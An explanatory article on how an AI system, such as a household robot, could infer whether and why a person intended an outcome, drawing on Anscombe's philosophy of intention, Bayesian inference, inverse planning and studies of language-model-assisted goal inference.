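# How an AI could infer that a person intended an outcome

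## What it means for an outcome to be intended

Inferring a person's intention means working out what they were trying to bring about from their actions or the effects of those actions. People do this all the time without noticing. An AI system that works around people also needs some version of this skill, because if it can't tell intended outcomes from by-products, it will eventually undo something that someone wanted.

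A household robot comes into the kitchen on a winter evening and finds the window open. A few minutes earlier Mara, who lives there, burnt a pan. She opened the window to clear the smoke, so that the smoke alarm would stay silent and her baby would sleep. The room is now cold. The robot saw none of this, and must decide whether to shut the window based on the open window, the cold room and perhaps a blackened pan in the sink.

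The robot here is the observer, the system that tries to explain what a person did. It has to explain an outcome, which is a state of the world that follows from an action or event, whether or not anyone wanted it. The open window, the clear air, the silent alarm and the cold are all outcomes. A goal is an outcome towards which behaviour is directed. Mara's behaviour was directed at clear air, a silent alarm and a sleeping baby, but not at a cold kitchen.

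A subgoal is a goal that someone pursues because it helps to reach another goal, called its parent goal. Clearing the smoke was a subgoal, and keeping the alarm silent was its parent goal. A goal can be both, since keeping the alarm silent was itself a subgoal of keeping the baby asleep.

The cold is a side effect, which is an outcome of a deliberate act that was not part of the reason for acting. Mara surely knew that opening the window would let in cold air, but foreseeing an outcome does not make it a goal. The burnt pan is an accident, which is an outcome that a person causes without meaning to do what caused it. Mara meant to cook, but she did not mean to leave the pan on the heat for so long. If she had caught the window latch with her elbow while reaching for a cloth, the open window would have been an accident too, and the robot might have found the kitchen in exactly the same state.

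Desires and intentions are both states of mind, but intending something means being committed to doing it, usually as part of a plan, and not just wanting it. Mara can want the winter to end, but she cannot intend that. She could also have wanted fresh air all evening without ever deciding to get up and let it in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) reports the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that even a person's strongest desire does not amount to an intention, because it need not commit them to act.

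People also intend things they would much rather avoid. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, searched criminal law for definitions that might fit autonomous software, and concluded that a person must aim at what they directly intend but need not find it desirable. The standard example is a dental patient who has a tooth out to end a toothache, though hardly anyone likes having it done. Ashton also cites a 1960 English case in which a man bribed a mayor to try to expose corruption. The court found that he had still intended to corrupt a public official. Means therefore count as intended along with ends. Mara intended the window to be open even if she hated the draught.

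### One act, many descriptions

When Mara opened a window, she also let out smoke, cooled the room, made a hinge squeak and probably added to the heating bill. The question "Did she do this on purpose?" has no answer until somebody says which of these things "this" refers to.

In her classic treatment of this problem, *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks, 2009) distinguishes between using "Why?" to request evidence, a cause or a person's reason for acting. Anscombe meant the last of these. Suppose someone tells Mara that the kitchen window is open, and she asks "Why?" The answer "I can feel the draught" gives evidence, "The latch broke" gives a cause, and "To let the smoke out" gives a reason for acting.

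The question "Why did you do that?" sometimes does not apply. A person can reject it by replying that they did not know they were doing the thing. They can also answer with a cause that is not a reason. For example, someone who knocks a cup off the table because a face at the window made them jump had no reason for knocking it off. But "No particular reason" is a valid answer, and an act done for no particular reason is still intentional, even if idle.

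Whether an act is intentional depends on what the person knows, so the same act can be intentional under one description and not under another. *Anscombe's Intention*, a digital teaching essay from God and the Good Life, reprints Anscombe's example of a man who may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is oak or that it belongs to Smith. Sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same act. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the similar example of Oedipus, who with one blow intentionally struck a man and unintentionally struck his father.

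Anscombe's best-known example is a man pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house. Someone has contaminated the source with a slow poison. The people in the house are party chiefs who control a great state and are exterminating the Jews, and the poisoner has calculated that good men will come to power if the chiefs die. The poisoner has told the man at the pump all of this. As the man pumps, his arm goes up and down, his muscles contract, his arm casts a shadow that looks like a face on a rockery, and the pump clicks out a rhythm. Anscombe asks what the man is doing.

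In Anscombe's example, a man moves his arm to work a pump, works the pump to fill a house's water supply, and fills the supply with poisoned water to kill the people who live there. These are four descriptions of the same act, each wider than the one before, and they run from means to end. Anscombe calls this the A–D order. Each description after the first states an intention in the act as previously described, and the last can be given as the intention of all the earlier ones. The man also casts a shadow and makes a clicking rhythm, but these are not part of the series because he has no reason for making them and may not know that he is.

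The series answers "why" when read upwards and "how" when read downwards. *The Intention of Intention* (Millgram, 2026) compares the descriptions to nesting dolls and points out that the person acting has to understand each connection as a way of getting to the next. Someone who says he is going upstairs to fetch a camera that he knows is in the basement has not given an intelligible reason. The connections depend on the person's own beliefs about what leads to what, which may be wrong, and the series extends only as far as he sees such connections. On Millgram's reading, the pumper's act extends only as far as the change of government, because he hopes a good society will follow but has no idea how it would.

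Mara pushed the window to open it, opened it to let the smoke out, let the smoke out to keep the alarm silent, and wanted the alarm silent so that the baby would sleep. Anscombe held that asking "What for?" loses its point once a person has said what is desirable about the thing they want, and few people would need to be told why a sleeping baby is desirable. The links depend on Mara's beliefs, as the camera case suggests. She can have opened the window to keep the alarm quiet even if its battery was dead, but not if she knew it was dead.

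If asked why she cooled the room, she can't say that she didn't know she was doing it, but she can say that it wasn't her aim. Philosophers disagree about whether such an answer shows that an act wasn't intentional. Anscombe considers a man who pumps water into a house knowing that it is poisoned, and who says he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job. She holds that this kind of answer does not mark an intentional act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the opposite view, that a paid pumper who continues after learning of the poison does poison the household intentionally, although he does not intend their deaths. In English law, side effects that a person knew to be virtually certain fall under oblique intent, which Ashton notes is enough for murder in some cases.

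Much of this dispute is about the word "intentionally" and about blame, and it hardly matters for the robot. On any of these views, Mara had no reason to want the kitchen cold, so warming it again would not frustrate her.

Anscombe's account has problems as a definition. It relies on the idea that people know what they are doing, and why, without observing themselves. Speaks objects that self-deceived people act intentionally while holding false beliefs about their reasons, and that a dizzy person may feel himself falling, and feel the dizziness causing it, without falling on purpose. He concludes that her way of marking off intentional actions fails. He seems right about the definition, but his objections do little to undermine the ordering of descriptions, which is the part an observer needs.

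A more practical difficulty is that the observer has to ask the person who acted. Mara may not be there to ask, and even if she is, she could lie. Millgram notes how absurd it would be if the pumper could escape a charge of murder by saying that he had only intended to get paid. The "Why?" series describes what the observer is looking for, but not how to infer it from a cold kitchen.

### Acting intentionally, acting with an intention, and intending to act

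In everyday talk, people group three different things together as intention. Suppose Mara opened a window intentionally. She did so with the further intention of clearing the smoke. She also has an intention for the future, which is to shut the window in ten minutes, when the air is clear.

Any of these can occur without the others. A person can open a window on purpose for no particular reason, with no further intention. Many deliberate acts, such as waving to a friend, are unplanned. A person can also intend to do something before starting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who intends to write a book review but has not yet opened the book. That person's behaviour so far may not show the intention.

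Anscombe thought it implausible that "intention" has three unrelated meanings, as "bank" has two, and philosophers have since tried to explain what its three uses have in common. Most now treat intention as a state of mind and explain the other uses in terms of it. A minority, closer to Anscombe, hold that a person who intends to do something is already in the process of doing it. Their view has trouble with the unopened book, since the person has not started reading, although its defenders reply that someone can be in the process of doing something while having done very little towards it. Treating intention as a state of mind is simpler for an observer that has to represent plans nobody has started on.

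A matching state of mind does not guarantee an intended outcome. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *G. E. M. Anscombe (1919—2001)* describes a climber who has a suicidal impulse, is so shocked by it that he loses concentration and lets go, and falls to his death. The impulse caused the fall, but the fall was still an accident. Mara could likewise decide to open the window, hurry across the kitchen, slip, and knock it open with her shoulder. She intended to open it and it opened because of her, but she did not open it intentionally. Someone who saw only the open window could not tell whether she had opened it intentionally.

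The robot's decision depends mostly on whether Mara intends to come back in ten minutes, which is the hardest intention to detect because nothing in the room shows it. A working latch and a still night suggest that someone opened the window deliberately, and a burnt pan suggests why.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Courts have always had to infer intent without observing it directly. Ashton quotes an English trial judge who told a jury that they could not "take the top of a man's head off" to see his intent, and had to decide it from what he did, what he said and the circumstances. Jurors rely on judgement to make this inference, but an AI system can calculate it, usually with Bayes' rule.

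The prior is how probable an explanation is before the new evidence. The likelihood is how probable that evidence would be if the explanation were true. The posterior is how probable the explanation is given that evidence. It equals the explanation's prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of those products for all the explanations, so that the posteriors add up to one.

Imagine 100 winter evenings on which someone in Mara's house opened the kitchen window. They did it to clear smoke on 20 evenings and to freshen a stuffy room on the other 80, so the priors are 20% and 80%. A burnt pan was in the sink on 18 of the 20 smoky evenings and 4 of the 80 stuffy ones, so the likelihoods are 90% and 5%. The robot sees a burnt pan, which leaves the 22 evenings that had one. They were clearing smoke on 18 of those, so the posterior for smoke is about 82%.

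The posterior depends on the prior as well as the likelihood, so the two can differ, although they are close here and easy to confuse. If smoke had been the reason on only 2 evenings in 100, the same pan with the same likelihoods would raise the probability that smoke was the reason to no more than 27%. Evidence that every explanation predicts equally well doesn't change their probabilities. The cold room is an example, since the kitchen gets cold whatever the reason for opening the window. The rule also compares only the explanations on the list, so if nobody included Mara's elbow, no amount of evidence will add it.

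### What the observer has to answer

The robot's problem comes down to four questions, and an answer to one of them does not settle the next.

1. Did someone act? The wind can open a window, and so can a worn latch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Donald Davidson's proposal that an action is something a person does that was intentional under some description. By that standard Mara acted even in the elbow case, because she was reaching for a cloth on purpose.
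2. Was this effect meant? She meant the smoke to go. The cold came with it.
3. What was it for? If the robot stops at "clearing smoke", it might shut the window and switch on a roaring extractor fan, which would clear the air and wake the baby.
4. What did the person have in mind? An observer can make a goal attribution, the claim that behaviour is directed at a certain outcome, without any claim about how the person represents that outcome. An intention model goes further and represents what Mara meant to do, what she believed about the alarm, and the plan the act belonged to. If that plan includes coming back to shut the window in ten minutes, the robot can leave it alone.

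## Inferring a goal from actions the observer has seen

Suppose this time that the robot is in the kitchen and sees Mara get up and open the window. It can rule out the wind and the worn latch as causes, so it only has to work out what she wanted. It could use inverse planning, a well-studied method of inferring goals by working out which ones would have led a roughly rational planner to take the observed actions. The planner is the observer's assumption about how a person like Mara turns goals and beliefs into actions, mistakes included.

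Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare the method with vision. Graphics software produces an image from a description of a scene, and vision reverses this process by working out the scene from the image. Similarly, the observer reverses planning by working out a person's goal from their actions. Both problems are hard because many scenes could produce the same image and many goals could lead to the same action.

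The robot would proceed as follows:

1. List the goals Mara might have and give each one a prior.
2. For each goal, use the planner to predict how probable each of her available actions would be.
3. Look up the probability that each goal gave to the action she took. This is the likelihood.
4. Update the priors with Bayes' rule.

If Mara does something else, the robot repeats the procedure from step 2 with the posterior as its new prior. In symbols:

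P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The terms, from left to right, are the posterior, the likelihood and the prior. The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to", because the products still have to be rescaled. Baker and colleagues also make every term depend on the environment, because walls, locks and thermostats determine what a person can do.

The robot applied the same rule to the burnt pan, but there it got the likelihoods by counting from a record of 100 evenings. Nobody has such a record for most of what people do, and some older systems for recognising plans needed either ready-made probabilities or a large dataset of observed behaviour. Here the likelihoods come from a planner, which can produce one for an action the robot has never seen, in a kitchen it has never visited.

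### Allowing for imperfect choices

If the planner assumed that Mara always takes the best action, one clumsy move would give her real goal a likelihood of zero, and no later evidence could bring it back. Researchers therefore usually assume that people choose noisily. The most common formula for this is the softmax rule, which many papers call Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | g) = exp(β × V(a, g)) ÷ Σ exp(β × V(a′, g))

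- P(a | g) is the probability that a person with goal g takes action a.
- V(a, g) is the value of the action for that goal, after subtracting its costs.
- exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. It turns differences in value into ratios of probability.
- Σ adds up the same expression for every available action a′, so that the probabilities sum to one.
- β sets how closely choices follow values. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and at a very high β they almost always pick the best action.

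With β = 1, an action worth one point more than another is about 2.7 times as probable.

Say Mara can open the window, turn down the heating or do nothing. If she wants the smoke out, these actions are worth 3, 0 and 0 to her. If she wants a cooler room, they are worth 1, 3 and 0, since turning down the heating cools the room without a draught. If she has neither aim, she picks an action at random. The robot's priors for these three possibilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. These numbers are invented for illustration.

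Under the smoke goal, exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(0) is 1, so the probability of opening the window is 20.1 ÷ (20.1 + 1 + 1), or 0.91. Under the cooling goal it is 2.7 ÷ (2.7 + 20.1 + 1), or 0.11. When Mara opens the window, the robot gets the following:

| Mara's aim | Prior | Likelihood of opening the window | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let the smoke out | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.182 | 0.54 |
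| Cool the room | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.057 | 0.17 |
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.100 | 0.29 |

The products add up to 0.339, and dividing each product by that total gives the posteriors. Cooling the room was the most probable aim before she moved, and it is now the least probable. Opening the window cools the room, but a person who wanted that would probably have turned down the heating.

The robot's conclusion depends heavily on the fact that Mara could have used the heating control but didn't. If the kitchen had no heating control, she could only open the window or do nothing, and the same values and priors would give probabilities of 0.27 for smoke, 0.52 for cooling and 0.21 for neither. The robot should then draw a different conclusion from exactly the same movement. An observer therefore needs to know what a person could have done as well as what they did.

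Suppose she then turns the heating down as well. With the same values, the posteriors become 0.09 for smoke, 0.54 for cooling and 0.37 for neither. "Neither" becomes more probable because her two actions don't fit either goal very well. Including random behaviour in the list lets the robot detect the poor fit, but not identify the missing goal.

The answer also depends on β, which the observer can't see directly. After Mara opens the window, the probability of smoke is 0.39 with β = 0.5 and 0.65 with β = 2. A more basic limitation is that the rule treats mistakes as random, while a person may misjudge the same thing in the same way every time. Wrong assumptions about rationality can lead the observer to infer the wrong goal. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses the rule but acknowledges that it leaves out other kinds of approximate rationality.

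The AI also needs a way to set the priors. NIPE gives a higher prior to goals that a person can reach with little effort, on the assumption that people tend to go for what is nearby.

### Comparing inverse planning with human judgement

Baker and colleagues tested whether people's judgements about goals resemble this calculation's output. They showed participants an overhead view of a simple maze with a small circle moving through it and leaving a trail. They told participants that the circle was an intelligent alien heading for a goal. Until the alien reached its goal, the planner they tested gave it a penalty of one unit for a straight step or for standing still, and about 1.4 for a diagonal step. A roughly rational alien would therefore take a short route.

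The planner also needs some idea of what a goal can be. The paper opens with a woman who is walking down the street, stops, turns round and starts running the other way. She may be moving erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have posted a letter and be rushing off to her next errand. Baker and colleagues turned these explanations into rival priors over goals, and added a simpler alternative that uses no planning over the whole path:

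- The fixed-goal model assumes that the alien pursues one place until it gets there. It can explain a detour only as noise.
- The changing-goal model lets the alien switch to another goal after any step, with a probability γ.
- The subgoal model lets the alien pass through another place on the way to its final goal. A parameter κ sets how probable this is beforehand.
- The motion cue looks only at the latest step and picks the object that the alien moved towards. Mathematically it is the changing-goal model with γ set to 1, so that earlier steps no longer count.

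In Experiment 1, 16 participants watched animations that paused partway, and rated how likely the alien was to be heading for each of three marked places, A, B and C. There were 99 animations. A wall separated the start from the far corners, where A and B were, and in some mazes a gap in the wall offered a shortcut to B.

In the most informative trials, the alien went round the wall instead of through the gap, and its last few steps then pointed equally to A and B. In Baker and colleagues' examples, people still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, presumably because an alien heading for B would have used the gap. The motion cue gave A and B about equal ratings because it doesn't include the earlier part of the path. When the alien then turned sharply towards B, people switched to B, but the fixed-goal model still gave A the higher rating. Only the changing-goal model matched people's ratings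 at both moments.

In Experiment 2, 16 participants saw a whole path and then rated what the alien "had in mind" at an earlier point along it. Their ratings varied from point to point. The fixed-goal and subgoal models predicted these ratings poorly because they could produce only one answer for the entire path.

The 23 participants in Experiment 3 watched the same alien make up to four trips to a single visible goal. They then judged whether, from a new starting place, it would take a direct route or one that went through a particular spot. People expected the alien to visit the spot if its earlier trips had gone there without an obstacle to explain the detour. They were more confident after longer detours and after more trips.

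The correlations between each model and the participants' average ratings were as follows, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation:

| Model | Experiment 1: goal so far | Experiment 2: goal at an earlier point | Experiment 3: next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Motion cue | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

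Baker and colleagues used cross-validation to check that the models didn't merely fit the quirks of one dataset. In Experiment 1, the changing-goal model beat the motion cue by only 0.01, though the difference was statistically significant. On most paths, looking at the last step worked about as well as inverse planning. The difference came from the trials with a gap in the wall, where the alien's early choices mattered and its recent ones were ambiguous.

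The subgoal model predicted best in Experiment 3 because it could use past detours to expect the same detour again. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route, and the changing-goal model treated a repeated detour as a repeated change of mind. However, an observer that posits enough subgoals can fit any path. A Bayesian observer limits this by giving complicated goals a lower prior probability, so that a small wobble in the path doesn't justify inferring an extra subgoal. Working out how subgoals fit into larger plans is harder, and the maze experiments cover only the simplest case.

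So no single idea of a goal worked in every experiment. Baker and colleagues suggest that people pick the kind of goal that best explains all the behaviour they have seen in a given setting. In support of this, the model that best accounted for the full set of paths in each experiment was also the one closest to people's ratings. The best noise setting, β, also varied. For the best model, it was 2 in Experiment 1, 0.5 in Experiment 2 and 5 in Experiment 3.

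These results are good evidence of how people judge simple movements, but weaker evidence that the judgements are right, because the experimenters drew the paths and no alien had a real goal to check against. The instructions also told participants that the circle was an intelligent creature, the first two experiments marked every possible goal with a letter, and the models assumed that the alien knew the whole maze. A robot watching Mara would have to supply all of this itself.

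### Plans that are short-sighted or fail

People often start a task before they have thought it through. Mara might go to the window, find it locked, and go back for the key. Walking away is an inefficient way to open a window, but when she returns with the key, anyone watching would take that as confirmation that she wants the window open.

The softmax rule handles such cases awkwardly because it assumes that Mara knows the best plan and errs only in carrying it out. It can also take a lot of computation, since the observer may have to work out the best plan for every possible goal before it can judge a single step. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) instead attributes the error to planning. It models the person as a planner that looks ahead a limited distance, carries out a partial plan, and plans again when that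 plan runs out or something unexpected happens.

How far the planner thinks ahead varies at random. Each time it plans, it draws a search budget, the number of situations it may examine before it has to move. Medium budgets are the most common, on the assumption that very short plans are little use and very long ones take too much effort. The search is also noisy. It usually explores the situations that look closest to the goal and are easiest to reach, but sometimes it explores a worse one.

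Their algorithm for inferring goals with this planner is Sequential Inverse Plan Search. It maintains a set of hypotheses, each of which pairs a goal with a partial plan for reaching it. After each new observation, it does the following:

1. It extends the plans that have run out or no longer fit the situation, and leaves the others alone. This saves much of the computation.
2. It raises the weight of hypotheses that predicted what happened and lowers the weight of the rest.
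3. If a few hypotheses have come to hold nearly all the weight, it discards weak ones and makes copies of strong ones. It may then try out a goal close to where the agent now is, or a new plan that branches off near the point where the old one went wrong.

The algorithm estimates a goal's posterior probability by adding up the weights of the hypotheses that share that goal. It can reintroduce a goal it has dropped, so it can correct an early mistake.

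Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tried inferring an agent's goal from its actions in a maze with locked doors, where each key is used up when it opens a door. The agent wants one of three coloured gems. In one example, it picks up a key but later has to turn back for another. The algorithm at first rates the yellow gem as the more likely goal, then switches to the blue one when the agent turns back. In another example, the agent uses its only key on the first door on the way to the blue gem, when it should have collected two more keys first, so it can no longer reach the gem. The algorithm still infers that blue was the goal, because a short-sighted planner who wanted the blue gem could easily have done this.

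Eight people judged the same ten paths as the new algorithm and an older method that computes softmax choices for every goal in advance. Six of the paths were inefficient or ended in failure. The new algorithm's correlation with people's average judgements was 0.89, against 0.51 for the older method. On the path where the agent turned back, the older method kept giving the yellow gem a high probability, because softmax noise makes it fairly likely that an agent will undo its own steps. Eight people are too few to settle much, but the paths show what kind of behaviour the two methods interpret differently.

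The two methods were closer in accuracy. In the gem maze, Sequential Inverse Plan Search ranked the true goal first 74% of the time after seeing a quarter of each path, compared with 44% for the older method. After three-quarters of each path, it was still at 74%, while the older method had reached 80%. However, that version of the older method had the unrealistic advantage of access to the test paths beforehand. Without that access, its calculation failed to converge and its accuracy stayed at chance, 33%.

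Most of these paths came from simulated agents, many of which planned exactly as the algorithm assumed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore also used paths from five people. Three quarters of the way through these paths, the algorithm ranked the true goal first in 79% of cases in the gem maze and 73% in a task where the agent spells words with blocks. These results are encouraging because nobody had tuned the planner to those people, but the maze had only three possible goals and the block task only five.

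A robot that helps people needs to infer goals from failed attempts more than most observers do, because people can often use help most when they fail. If Mara tries to open a window and gives up because it is stuck, the robot should not conclude that she never wanted it open.

### Where the candidate goals come from

All of these calculations start from a list of possible goals that someone has written. In the mazes, the possible goals were few and visible. In a kitchen, they could include letting out smoke, calling to a neighbour, checking the weather or freeing a wasp, and a complete list would be endless. The robot needs a way to generate a few plausible goals quickly.

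*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that people think of possible goals by association. The observer knows which subgoals tend to occur together, so seeing one completed brings a whole goal to mind. For example, someone who has seen a kettle boiled will think of tea. The observer then uses inverse planning to rule out goals that don't explain the person's actions.

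The test of this idea used Block Words, the block-spelling task from the earlier work, but without a list of possible words. An observer watches someone stack lettered blocks and guesses the word they are spelling. The available blocks in each round could spell between 145 and 807 English words. Checking all of them would be slow, because the computation needed for exact inference grows in proportion to the number of goals.

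Suppose the letters "ink" are already in a stack, and the observer guesses that the person is spelling "pink". The person then puts the letter "t" on top of the "p". Someone spelling "pink" would be unlikely to cover the letter they needed next, so the observer should drop the guess. An observer relying only on association would keep it, because "pink" still completes "ink".

After each move, the algorithm uses a simple statistical model of letter sequences to propose a few words that could complete what is on the table. It works out how someone spelling each word would probably have acted, then weights the word by its prior probability and by how well those predicted actions match the actual moves. It divides this weight by the probability of proposing the word, because otherwise a word would gain weight just for being likely to be proposed. The algorithm also updates the weights of its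 earlier guesses to reflect the new move, then keeps only a small number of guesses.

In the experiment, 100 people in the United States each played 8 of 16 rounds. They could type in as many guesses as they liked and delete those they had given up on. A correct answer earned a bonus that shrank with the number of guesses, which discouraged players from listing every possible word. In some rounds, players had to reject an obvious word because one move would have been irrational if that word were the goal, as with "pink". Others were garden paths, in which the early moves suggested one word but turned out to be preparation for another.

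Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured how much the model's distribution of guesses overlapped with people's, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The combined algorithm scored between 0.33 and 0.36, depending on how many guesses it maintained, and scored highest when it maintained two at a time. Exact inference over every possible word scored 0.31, and association alone scored 0.30 to 0.32.

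These differences are small, and two halves of the human group agreed with each other at only 0.44, so the models could not have scored much higher. The rounds with an irrational move are more informative. In those rounds, people and the combined algorithm were both considerably more accurate than association alone, which suggests that people check their guesses against what a sensible person would have done. In garden-path rounds, people also stuck with their early guesses, as the algorithm did when it had only a couple of guesses to work with. An AI observer has no reason to copy that weakness, except to predict how another person will misread the scene.

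If nothing leads the robot to consider the wasp, the wasp stays off the list, as Mara's elbow did earlier, and the robot may be quite confident in a wrong explanation. Proposing new goals after every move helps, because a later action may suggest a goal that an earlier one didn't. The letter statistics used in Block Words would be useless in a kitchen, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggested that language models might supply the associations needed in more general settings.

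### Using language models to propose goals and predict actions

A large language model is trained on many descriptions of people acting for reasons, so it can list candidate goals that might explain an action, such as opening a window. It can also estimate what a person with a given goal would do next, which could replace a hand-built planner. Several recent systems use a language model for one or both of these tasks and use Bayes' rule to weigh the evidence.

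In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) built a system in which a language model writes hypotheses and estimates how likely each action would be under each one. The system then uses the estimates for the action the person took to update the probability of each hypothesis. They tested it on an imaginary diner choosing among Chinese, Mexican and Japanese restaurants. The diner starts where only the Chinese restaurant is visible, walks on until the Japanese restaurant comes into view, then turns back and eats Chinese food.

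If the Japanese restaurant turned out to be closed, the walk makes sense for someone who likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second. If it was open, the same walk shows no clear preference. The observer has to consider that the diner couldn't see the restaurant until they got there.

In the first study, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote 20 hypotheses about the diner's tastes. All the methods worked from this list, and each hypothesis started with a probability of 5%. When the Japanese restaurant was closed, the combined system raised the expected hypothesis to 48.4% on average over ten runs. GPT-4o gave it 1.2% when answering directly and 11.9% when asked to reason step by step in a single prompt. Two more elaborate prompting methods, ReAct and Reflexion, gave it 3.7% and 0.3%, and raised the probability that the diner preferred Chinese food. They apparently gave too much weight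 to where the diner ended up, much as the motion cue did in the mazes.

When the restaurant was open, the combined system gave the same hypothesis only 0.3%. It put 41.8% on three hypotheses that described weak or inconsistent preferences, compared with 12.6% for GPT-4o answering directly, so it was not just biased towards Japanese food. Since every method had the same 20 hypotheses, the first study shows the benefit of organising the inference but gives little evidence about whether the model can generate the right goal. GPT-4o is also well behind current models, which may need less help with a puzzle this small.

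*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) describes a version of this inference that covers goals and beliefs together, using a language model to approximate the probability of each action. In practice, the method selects the hypothesis with the highest accumulated likelihood. This is the same as choosing the highest posterior only if all the priors are equal. In the earlier case where smoke was the reason on 2 evenings in 100, this shortcut would choose smoke after seeing a burnt pan, even though the posterior for smoke was 27%.

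In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) had a person and a physical robot arm take turns building a structure from nine coloured pieces. Each had a picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side but couldn't see the other's picture, so the robot had to infer what its partner was trying to build.

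For each picture the person might have, a language model predicted what someone with that picture would do, without solving a separate planning problem for each one. Another call to the model compared the predictions with the person's moves so far, and the result served as the likelihood in a Bayesian update. An ordinary program checked that the robot's own proposed moves were physically possible, since a language model can easily suggest putting a piece in mid-air.

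Five graduate students worked with the full system, with a version that did not estimate their goal, and with a policy that had learned the task beforehand by trial and error (reinforcement learning). They took an average of 5.2 steps with the full system and 6.4 without the goal estimate. Only one student finished with the learned policy, and the other four gave up in frustration. Afterwards, their average trust ratings were 84.9 for the full system, 81.1 for the version without the goal estimate, and 57.1 for the learned policy.

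With five participants, the gap between 5.2 and 6.4 steps is weak evidence at most. The robot's goal estimate started at 25% for each of four possible pictures, and the average probability of the correct one rose after both of the updates the robot had time to make. But the robot could also learn from what its partner said, so this rise does not show how much it could have learned from actions alone. Mangalindan and colleagues list better calibrated probabilities as future work, and a robot needs those before it can treat 60% as a reason to wait and 95% as a reason to act.

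When a person's actions fit several goals, it makes sense for an AI to use conversation as well. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a cooking robot that combines what people say with what they do. In the paper's example, someone asks for a quick Italian dinner and starts boiling water. The robot considers pasta and rice, fetches pasta, and sees the person put it in the pot. The available ingredients still allow several pasta dishes, so the robot asks whether the person wants red or white sauce, and fetches a tomato when they answer "red".

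The robot asks only when it expects the answer to be informative enough to justify the interruption. Ghose and colleagues report that it predicted goals more steadily and made significantly fewer mistakes than the methods they compared it with. In Mara's kitchen, a robot that gives smoke a probability of 0.54 could learn a lot by asking her, though it would have to ask quietly because a baby is asleep nearby.

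## Inferring that someone acted when only the result is visible

Now suppose the robot comes in after Mara has left. A metal hook on the frame is holding the kitchen window wide open. Before the robot can infer why someone opened the window, it has to decide whether anyone did.

It can use Bayes' rule again, this time to compare "a person did this" with "this just happened". Say there is a 0.10 chance that someone has opened the window since the robot last looked, and a 0.02 chance that the latch has failed. People who open this window leave it wide open and hooked half the time. A failed latch would let the window swing about, and the hook would hardly ever drop into place by itself. With these invented numbers, the robot gets the following:

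| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of a wide-open, hooked window | Prior × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person opened it | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| The latch failed | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |

The first product is 250 times the second, so the odds are 250 to 1 that a person opened the window. If only a person or a failed latch could have opened it, the probability that a person did is 99.6%. The state of the window contributes a factor of 50 to these odds, and the priors contribute a factor of 5. If the window had been slightly ajar, with likelihoods of 0.1 for a person and 0.6 for a failed latch, the products would have been 0.010 and 0.012, and the robot could not have told whether a person or a failed latch was responsible.

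The 250 to 1 result is evidence only that someone moved the window, not that they meant to. Mara may have opened it to clear the smoke, but someone could also have hooked it back to wipe the sill and forgotten about it, or knocked it open by accident. The calculation didn't compare these possibilities with each other, so the robot can't use the result as the odds that Mara wanted the window open.

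The hook is good evidence that someone acted because it is orderly, and faults rarely produce order. Even infants seem to make this connection. *Early understandings of the link between agents and order* (Newman, Keil and colleagues, 2010) found that by 12 months, infants associate agents with creating order and inanimate objects with creating disorder.

Order is weaker evidence of a person when something else could explain it. Suppose the hook has a spring and catches whenever the window swings wide. A failed latch and a gust of wind could easily leave the window hooked open. If that raises the probability of finding it hooked open after a latch failure from 0.01 to 0.3, the odds favoring a person over a failed latch drop from 250:1 to about 8:1. The window looks the same with either kind of hook, so the robot has to know how the hook works to judge the evidence.

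### Goals and mechanisms as rival explanations

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) develops a more general way to compare a goal-directed explanation with a mechanical one. The method requires a record of behaviour, not just a result, so the robot could use it if, for example, a sensor had logged the window's position all evening.

The method builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people can explain the same system in terms of physics or in terms of beliefs and desires. Orseau and colleagues call a system a device when it is described by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent when it is described by what it is trying to achieve. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case because "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the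 room close to the chosen temperature" are about equally simple descriptions of it.

The observer lists many possible devices and many possible agents, and gives each a prior. It then works out how probable each one makes the observed behaviour. For the agents, this is the inverse planning calculation from the previous section. If both groups start with a probability of one half, then:

P(agent | behaviour) = A ÷ (A + D)

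A is the average probability of the behaviour across the agents on the list, weighted by the prior probability of each agent, and D is the same average for the devices.

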